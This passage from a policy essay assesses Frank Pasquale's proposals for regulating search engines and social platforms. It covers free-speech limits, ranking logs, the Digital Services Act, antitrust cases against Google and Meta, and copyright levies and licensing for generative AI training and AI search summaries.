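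American free speech law is a serious obstacle to the bans. A speaker at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute called the planned neo-Nazi march in Skokie, Illinois, the most famous episode in the American free speech tradition's dealings with antisemitism. The courts upheld the marchers' rights even though many Holocaust survivors lived in Skokie. Under current doctrine, the government may punish incitement only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. That would cover an immediate call to attack a minority, but hardly any of the sites that worried Pasquale. The rule reflects a fear that officials who can ban hateful speech will eventually call their critics hateful. Some scholars accept that risk. Netanel (2023), in *Applying Militant Democracy to Defend Against Social Media Harms*, draws on the idea that a democracy may restrict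 those who would use its freedoms to destroy it.

Labels are easier to defend because they remove nothing. Pasquale compares them to the labels on food and medicines, which American courts allow. But the courts accept compulsory labels most readily when they state plain facts, such as the amount of sugar in a drink. Whether a page is hateful is a judgement, and a company that must print the government's judgement next to its own results can object that the government is forcing it to speak. A label limited to checkable facts, such as who runs a site and what the group has published, would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

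The mildest restriction is already law in Europe. A 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice lets people ask a search engine to remove results for their own name that are inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, unless the public has an interest in finding them that way. In Pasquale's example, a woman got Google to stop showing news of her husband's murder twenty years earlier in searches for her name. The articles stayed online, and other searches still led to them. He calls this a middle way between censorship and anarchy. The rule protects private people well, but it has little to do with elections or propaganda, since the public has an interest in most of what voters read about candidates.

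### Logs and the Digital Services Act

The most practical remedy is to require companies to keep unalterable logs of the data they feed into their ranking systems. Pasquale argues that although machine learning may be too complex for a person to follow, people can follow a record of the inputs and use software to help check it. If four hundred new websites all linked to one Holocaust-denial page in the same week, for example, an inspector with the log could see the campaign without understanding the algorithm.

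This avoids some of the difficulties of his earlier plan for experts to read secret code, but it also reveals less. In the hypothetical YouTube case from 2008, the log would contain the comments and clicks for every video but not the weight Google gave them, so it would be more reliable for detecting outsiders who manipulate the system than for detecting a company that favours itself.

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, goes further than Pasquale's proposal in some respects. It places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess each year whether they endanger elections or public debate, and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how a recommendation system works. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks,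 under rules that took effect in October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

But the Act does not require a permanent, unalterable record of everything that enters a ranking. Companies must keep the documents behind their risk assessments for three years, and beyond that an investigator largely depends on what they chose to store. Pasquale had warned in 2010 that companies do not keep all their data. The Act therefore does more to answer his question of who may inspect companies' systems than his question of what inspectors will find. The auditors are also a weak point, because companies choose and pay their own.

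### A cap on the platforms' share

Pasquale's boldest suggestion is to limit the share of revenue that search engines and social networks may keep, and to make them pass the rest to newspapers and others whose work they depend on. American health insurers already face a similar limit. They may keep only part of the premiums they collect, usually 15 to 20 percent, to cover staff, offices and profit, and must spend the rest on care.

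Suppose a hypothetical platform earns $100 million from advertisements shown beside publishers' work and currently passes on $30 million. A 20 percent cap on its share would let it keep $20 million and require it to pay publishers $80 million, which is $50 million more than they receive now. With a 15 percent cap, they would receive $85 million.

The comparison fails on the question of who should get the money. An insurer pays a hospital for a particular operation, but when someone searches for a plumber and clicks on an advertisement, no newspaper has earned a share. If the law divided the money by clicks, the Macedonian teenager would be paid too, and if it paid only genuine news organisations, somebody would have to decide which ones are genuine. A cap on the percentage also leaves the platform with a reason to increase the total, which it does by holding people's attention. Pasquale's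 simpler alternative is to stop the platforms from avoiding tax and spend some of the revenue on public media. Nobody would have to trace each dollar to an article, although a government that pays for journalism may expect something in return.

### Pasquale's concessions

The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation's New York office introduced the essay by asking how such regulation could avoid becoming censorship. Pasquale takes this danger seriously, naming Thailand, Russia, China and Turkey as countries whose governments already police criticism online. A corrupt government could use labelling rules as an excuse to expel a popular platform, or tax one that carried effective criticism. Fossil fuel lobbyists might get regulators to make platforms monitor people who protest against pipelines. He concludes that his programme suits well-ordered democracies and could do harm elsewhere. But a country can stop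 being a well-ordered democracy after it has passed the law, and the new government inherits the powers.

He is more optimistic about preventing capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. His suggested protections include better pay, a ban of five to ten years on officials joining the companies they oversaw, and automatic funding like that of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency that does not depend on Congress for its yearly budget. Automatic funding protects an agency from a hostile legislature, but it did not prevent the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, from telling staff to stop most work and declining the next transfer of money in February 2025.

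The concession that most weakens Pasquale's own case concerns filter bubbles, the idea that personalised feeds let people avoid views they dislike. A common proposal is to show each side more of what the other thinks. Pasquale objects that nobody can predict whether this will produce understanding or disgust. He imagines a country with a moderate right that listens to arguments and a hard left that never does. Exposing each to the other would move people only to the left, rewarding the side that refused to listen. He cites must-carry rules, which he had discussed only a year earlier in *Platform Neutrality*, as one of the proposals open to this objection.

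Pasquale connects the problem to a dispute in political theory. Habermas thought that citizens argue and may learn from one another. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party, thought that politics divides people into friends and enemies, and that new information rarely changes anyone's loyalty. If many voters behave as Schmitt described, better information will not repair public debate, and a dominant party could use most of Pasquale's reforms to entrench itself.

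### Editors and bots

Pasquale therefore ends by recommending professional editors, because journalists can improve what people read even where giving the government more power would be unwise. *Duped by the Automated Public Sphere* describes how Facebook dismissed the low-status contract workers who edited its trending topics, after a thinly sourced report that they had suppressed conservative stories. False stories soon flooded the site. Pasquale wants Facebook to bring back human editors with more authority and open their decisions to some outside scrutiny. He rejects the excuse that there is too much material to supervise, since "executives and engineers listen" when copyright owners or advertisers complain.

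The example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the editors worked on a short list of topics beside the main feed and had never chosen the posts in the feed itself, where most of the false stories spread. A better precedent in the longer essay is Google's action in 2011 against content farms, companies that produced poor articles to match popular searches. Human reviewers judged pages, and Google used their judgements to set the standard that its software applied across the web.

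Asking Facebook to act as an editor was also hard to reconcile with Pasquale's earlier comparison of platforms to common carriers, which must serve everyone. He acknowledged this tension in *Preventing a Posthuman Law of Freedom of Expression*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in February 2018. He wrote that platforms take on different roles in different situations, sometimes editing and sometimes unable or unwilling to control their users. This view is more realistic than his 2016 demand that each company choose one role, but it lacks the simplicity that made the demand attractive.

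The essay mainly argues that free speech protects people first and software "only secondarily (if at all)". Pasquale wanted Congress to require rapid disclosure of the data and algorithms behind automated speech, and of the people it targets. If a company replied that its system was too complex to disclose, he thought Congress should be able to ban that way of targeting and arranging information. This improves on the content ban in the longer essay because it restricts opaque delivery rather than the message itself. But nobody can fully explain how a modern recommendation system makes a particular choice, so a strict version of the rule would ban almost every large feed.

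He also welcomed a California bill that would make bots identify themselves. California enacted a narrow version later in 2018, covering bots that conceal what they are to sell something or influence a vote. *New Laws of Robotics* generalized these concerns into four principles: AI should complement professionals and not replace them, should not counterfeit humanity, should not intensify arms races, and should always reveal who made, controls and owns it. Chapter 4, "The Alien Intelligence of Automated Media", applies them to news and social networks. An anonymous bot posing as a voter breaks at least the second and fourth principles, and a contest between rival bot armies breaks the third.

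### An experiment on X

In 2017, Pasquale had little experimental evidence that ranking changes political attitudes. One of the most direct tests since then is *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* published in 2025. The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 completed the study. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds without the company's help. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers targeted posts with at least four of them.

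After three days with normal feeds, the treatment groups spent seven days with altered ones. In one experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed the hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91 percent compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from the participant's own political side, which raised exposure by 23 percent. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

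| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth towards the other party | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 points | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 points | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The experiment supports Pasquale's basic claim that the order of a feed can affect how citizens regard one another. Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects to roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling, but the effects are small and their confidence intervals nearly reach zero. The study did not measure votes, violence or belief in false stories, so it does not test his claims about the election and Roof. It also does not show that X's usual algorithm polarises people more than a plain one would. The researchers note that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation from switching to a chronological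 feed. In other trials, showing people more from the opposing party reduced polarisation in one case and increased it in another. Pasquale had conceded this uncertainty.

Pasquale had argued that platforms resist reform because outrage keeps people clicking. In the week-long study, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones, and showing fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. X might therefore lose little money by reducing them. That would weaken Pasquale's explanation of why platforms resist reform but support his argument that they can afford it. The study was too short to settle the question, and it did not measure advertising income.

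The experiment also complicates his preference for human editors. The language model identified hostile posts about as accurately as trained people agree with one another. It did so within seconds on each person's own feed, which no newsroom could manage. But people chose the eight features from earlier research on threats to democracy, and a platform could give the same software a different list without telling its users.

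## Antitrust, public utilities and AI-driven platforms, 2013 to 2026

Labels, logs and editors would not make Google or Facebook smaller. In 2013, after the FTC closed its search investigation, Pasquale published two articles on whether antitrust law could do more. He supports antitrust enforcement and thinks Google itself benefited from it. Pasquale (2013), in *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust*, recalls that American and European authorities stopped Microsoft from using Windows to push its own browser and media player, which left room for younger internet companies. But he thinks American courts now ask too narrow a question, and that more competition would not remove all of the harm.

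### What the price test misses

Congress passed the first antitrust laws partly to stop large companies from capturing politics. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), the legal scholar Robert Bork argued that courts should consider only consumer welfare. He wrote that a company may dominate a market because it serves people better, so punishing dominance takes away the reward for competing well. Courts largely accepted this. Pasquale replies that the approach suits businesses whose records lawyers can read and whose prices economists can measure. But Google charges searchers nothing, and the evidence of its intentions may be in millions of lines of code.

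Google responded to the FTC that competition is one click away. Pasquale points out that the complaints came from businesses trying to be found by searchers, and these businesses cannot solve their problem by switching to Bing.

*Privacy, Antitrust, and Power* (Pasquale, 2013) applies the criticism to personal data. Pasquale doubts that anyone weighs privacy when choosing a service in the way the standard economic model assumes. In that model, privacy is a feature like crash protection in a car. People who care about it will choose DuckDuckGo, a search engine that collects no personal data, and those who stay with Google show that they care less. Pasquale cites a study of 45,091 households in which only one or two of every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement. People also use a search engine to get to something else, and have little time to study the terms of every service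 they use on the way. Even a user who never mentions an illness on Gmail cannot be sure that her bank records or the websites she visits won't reveal it.

More competitors might even make matters worse, since competition had pushed broadband providers to seek income from their customers' data. He doesn't trust consent either, because prosperous people can pay someone to manage what companies learn about them, while people working several jobs can't. A right to refuse collection may therefore widen the gap between them. He would rather restrict what companies do with data and make them report how they use it and who they sell it to.

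His critics disagreed about both the problem and the remedy. Cooper (2013), in *Privacy and Antitrust*, also questioned the analogy between privacy and quality, but treated its weakness as a reason to keep privacy out of antitrust. *The Law and Economics of Data and Privacy in Antitrust Analysis*, which grew out of a talk by Geoffrey Manne, argues that collecting data often benefits consumers and that consumer protection law can deal with abuses. Pasquale's proposal is fairly close to this, because he asks for monitoring rather than a ban on collection.

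*Antitrust & Privacy* (2021) raises a harder objection, that almost nobody had tested whether large free platforms use their market power to offer less privacy. If small, competing websites treat data just as badly, dominance is not the cause. Pasquale partly concedes this when he says that competition can trample privacy. His case for special duties on the largest companies then has to rest on how much they know and how many people depend on them.

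Pasquale's remedy in both articles is supervision. He thinks regulators should keep Google from shutting out smaller firms in neighbouring fields, such as specialised search, rather than hope for another Google. In *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust* he proposes a technical committee like the one that oversaw Microsoft after its antitrust case. Google's defenders replied that Microsoft's committee had grown from three people to forty, and that Google changed its algorithm 500 times a year. Pasquale answers that the committee need only examine the changes behind a suspicious fall in rank. He wrote that what the committee should do about its findings was "not my central concern at this time".

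### Amazon as a government

In a 2017 essay for the LPE Project, *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*, Pasquale gives a broader account of why such companies need supervision. He argues that Amazon has gone from participating in a market to running it. While a state governs a territory, a company with what he calls functional sovereignty governs an activity, such as online shopping or room rental, by setting the terms on which others may trade and settling their disputes.

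Amazon gains this position in stages. Its shoppers attract sellers, who in turn attract more shoppers. Someone who wants garbage bags could go to Target's website, but would have to create an account and enter a card number again. Disputes give shoppers another reason to stay, because a customer with hundreds of past orders can threaten to take that business away from Amazon, whereas a one-off buyer has no such leverage over an unknown merchant. Turning to Amazon is sensible when small claims courts are overwhelmed and class actions have become harder to bring, but each person who does so makes the public courts matter a little less.

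Pasquale also cites as evidence the contest among cities for Amazon's second headquarters. Chicago offered to let the company keep $1.32 billion of its workers' income taxes, and Stonecrest, Georgia, offered land for a new town called Amazon.

In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Tech Firms Are Not Soverigns* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods grants that technology companies make law-like rules and resist regulation, but denies that this makes them sovereigns. The contest for the headquarters supports both views. The bids show how weak cities had become, yet Amazon abandoned its plans for New York in February 2019 after local politicians and activists opposed the subsidies. A government can still tax Amazon, sue it or change the law it operates under. But Amazon does have power over the merchants who depend on it, and they have no vote on its rules. The idea that Amazon is a sovereign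 works better as a reason to demand fair procedures for sellers than as a description of who rules.

### Breaking up or regulating

In *Tech Platforms and the Knowledge Problem* (*American Affairs*, 2018), Pasquale sorts reformers into two camps named after rival American founders. Jeffersonians want power dispersed, and would split Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp. Hamiltonians accept very large companies and want a government strong enough to control them. Some Hamiltonians think that search and social networks are natural monopolies, which improve as they pool more data, and that splitting them would slow AI development.

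The two camps disagree even about privacy. When Facebook cut off outside developers' access to its data, Jeffersonians suspected it of hoarding a resource that new companies needed. A Hamiltonian could welcome the decision, because one well-regulated company is easier to watch than thousands of unknown ones. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an outside app.

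Pasquale takes something from each camp, and his choice of remedy depends on why a company wants to be large. He would let a company grow if it needs scale to solve a practical problem, such as finding routes for self-driving cars, but would stop it from buying another firm mainly to gain bargaining power over customers or suppliers. He says authorities should have stopped Facebook from buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and imagines dozens of social networks whose users can reach one another, as customers of different telephone companies can. In *When Antitrust Becomes Pro-Trust* (2017), he adds that each merger pushes neighbouring firms to merge to keep up.

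Pasquale leans towards public-utility regulation for existing large platforms, because courts and agencies rarely undo old mergers. The government could require YouTube to carry certain content, limit the share of each transaction that a platform keeps, and monitor whether it treats sellers fairly. He also warns Jeffersonians that small firms can be bad employers and can have too little money to be worth suing.

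The test is hard to apply when one purchase serves both purposes. Google bought Waze, a traffic app whose driving data might help it build self-driving cars and also strengthen its hold on maps. Pasquale uses the example to show how the camps differ, but it is unclear how his own rule would apply. He is firmer about Amazon, which tracks which products sell and then offers its own versions. He would protect sellers against this practice even if it makes the economy more productive.

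Mainstream antitrust scholars disagree with him on this point. Hovenkamp (2026) argues that putting abstract political concerns ahead of tangible economic harm would bring higher prices, worse products and less innovation. Pasquale and Cederblom, in *The New Antitrust*, defend the broader approach that followed President Biden's 2021 order on competition, and say that sociology, political science and history give it a sound basis. Those disciplines may well show that concentrated power does harm, but they don't give a judge a way to decide how much more shoppers should pay to reduce that power.

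The FTC's case against Meta shows how delay can weaken an antitrust suit. The agency sued to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta years after the company bought them. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently holds a monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube now compete for the same users. The FTC appealed. A Jeffersonian could argue that the agency should have acted in 2012, while a sceptic could argue that competition developed without its intervention.

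### Google in court

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results, through exclusive contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion for default placement in 2021. Mehta also found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this volume helped it improve its search engine. This finding supports a point Pasquale had made since 2008. In 2013 he quoted Google's Peter Norvig in support of it, who said that the company did not have better algorithms, "we just have more data".

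The judgment shows that conventional antitrust law was stronger than Pasquale had feared, but it did less to address his original complaint. Several states had also accused Google of harming specialised services such as Yelp and Expedia by the way it displayed results. Mehta dismissed that claim in August 2023 because the states had not shown harm to competition.

In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and allowed it to keep paying for default placement. He banned exclusive contracts for search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some of its index and user data with qualified competitors. The remedy includes a technical committee, as Pasquale had suggested, but the committee helps enforce the order and has no general power to investigate why a website fell in the rankings. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

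Europe has been much tougher on self-preferencing. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for promoting its own shopping service and demoting rival ones, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. The Digital Markets Act, whose duties took effect for the first designated companies in March 2024, forbids self-preferencing on the largest platforms. A year later the Commission reached the preliminary view that Google was still favoring its own services. The Act provides the ban that Pasquale's early disclosure proposals lacked, and the ban applies even if a company discloses the preference.

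### Consent and compensation

Generative AI raised the question of what platforms owe the people whose work they use. In *Consent and Compensation* (2024), Pasquale and Haochen Sun, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, propose an opt-out for copyright owners and a levy on AI companies.

An owner could use the opt-out only after finding an AI output that copies or closely adapts her work. She would then send the company evidence of the copying and of her ownership. If the company accepted the complaint, it would have to prevent a repeat by removing the work from its data, filtering outputs or making the model "unlearn" it. It could instead explain why it thinks the output is lawful, and the owner could then sue. A company that ignored a valid notice would face a penalty. Nobody could refuse training in advance, even a novelist who objects to it on principle.

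The levy would compensate copyright owners who have not opted out and have no licensing deal. Pasquale and Sun suggest basing it on an AI company's spending or revenue. At 5 percent of revenue, a company earning $10 billion a year would pay $500 million. A company that has licensed everything it uses would pay nothing, and one with some licences would get a discount. Universities and very small businesses would pay little or nothing. An owner who opts out gives up her share of the levy and may negotiate her own deal.

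One objection to the levy is that it would pay each person almost nothing. Pasquale and Sun give the example of a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books used to train AI. A single levy of $5 million would provide about $25 per book, and one of $50 million about $250. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors came to about $3,000 per book, or $1.5 billion in all. But the settlement resolved claims over pirated copies, and the judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use and so needed no permission.

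Another objection is that the scheme would slow AI progress. They reply that few people use opt-outs, that researchers have trained good image models on a small fraction of the usual data, and that slower progress "is not an obvious harm". They also warn that models trained on other models' output will deteriorate. AI has improved so quickly since 2024 that this warning now adds little, so the case for the scheme depends mainly on fairness. The Yale Law Journal essay *ARTificial* disputes the fairness argument too, or at least the use of copyright to address the unfairness, arguing that copyright alone cannot address AI's effects on artists and that unethical conduct is not always illegal.

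Pasquale has since moved towards a market solution. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) name news publishers among those at risk, because AI can now paraphrase their work. In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright'*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) call for a new exclusive right over learning. AI companies would need a licence before training, at prices negotiated by brokers rather than set by the government. Auditors would check the training data, and employees who reported unlicensed use would receive rewards.

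This gives creators more control than the 2024 opt-out because it requires their permission first. But creators would have to opt in to be protected, and Pasquale argued in 2013 that schemes which depend on individual effort favour people with time and money. The brokers could also become powerful themselves. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the terms and intermediaries' fees now taking shape will be hard to change later.

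### Answers in place of links

Publishers' most urgent dispute with Google concerns AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results. According to interface, a European think tank, the summaries reach more than two billion users a month and appear in more than 60 percent of American Google searches. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, reports that publishers fear readers will read the summary and never visit their sites, while Google says that the summaries increase demand and that links inside them attract more clicks.

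The Columbia Journalism Review reports testimony from the Google antitrust hearings that the company can use publishers' work in AI Overviews even if they have opted out of AI training. To keep an article out of the summaries, a publisher may have to leave Google Search altogether. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI Antitrust and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* argues that Google once gained by sending people to the best source but now gains by keeping them on its own pages.

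In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in its AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. In January 2026 the British competition authority proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews while staying in search, a right that Mehta's order does not give them.

Pasquale's own proposals only partly fit the problem. A summary can use freshly retrieved articles, so a licence for training alone may not cover it, and a loose paraphrase would not trigger the 2024 opt-out. The levy comes closest, since Pasquale and Sun say that an AI "news service" which rewrites reporters' work should pay in proportion to what the original publishers invested, even if its version infringes no copyright. Even with payment, readers may never see the sources behind an answer. Dragomir (2026), in *Who Owns the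 Answer*, argues that the usual measures of media diversity, which count owners, outlets and audiences, were not designed for such automated answers.

### The case against him, and his replies

Chatbots are the best evidence yet that search dominance can end. Mehta wrote that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, which was one of his reasons for a milder remedy. In May 2025 an Apple executive, Eddy Cue, testified that searches in Apple's browser had fallen in April for the first time. OpenAI also built ChatGPT without Google's store of past queries, which weakens the claim that data keeps competitors out. Truth on the Market's *Debunking the Myth of a Data Barrier to Entry for Online Services* (2015) had called that claim "woefully unsubstantiated".

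Pasquale answered part of this in advance. In *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust* he wrote that if other giants squeezed Google out of a field and dominated it similarly, they would raise the same concerns. He had also said that students in a garage could not displace Google, and OpenAI needed billions of dollars, much of it from Microsoft. He could add that users are no better at judging a chatbot's answer than a search ranking, so the case for inspection would still hold if another company took the lead. These replies support oversight of whichever company dominates, but they leave undefended the claim that search is a natural monopoly. The case for treating Google as a utility depends partly on that claim.

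Critics also doubt that Google is carrying its monopoly into AI. It has paid Samsung to install Gemini on phones, which resembles its conduct in search, but a payment does not prove that rivals have lost the chance to compete. Mehta restricted exclusive deals for Gemini as a precaution, without finding that Google had monopolised AI. The publishers' dilemma is stronger evidence because it comes directly from Google's position in search. An AI company without a search engine cannot threaten a newspaper with the loss of its search traffic. But a regulator would still have to show that access to publishers' content gives Google's answers an advantage over rivals' answers to establish harm to competition.

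Utility regulation can protect established companies from competition. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air routes and fares, and it admitted no new major airline. Crandall and Hazlett (2022) fear similar results from a digital regulator, which could act without the evidence that antitrust courts demand while companies lobby it for favours. Pasquale's earlier safeguards against capture partly address this concern, and his levy spares small firms. He could also reply that most of his rules would apply only to dominant companies and would not require newcomers to obtain a permit, the requirement the Board used to keep airlines out. That defence is weaker for learnright, because Google and OpenAI could afford licences more easily than a new competitor, even if fees were proportional to size. They have also already trained their models on much of the material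 that the competitor would have to pay for.
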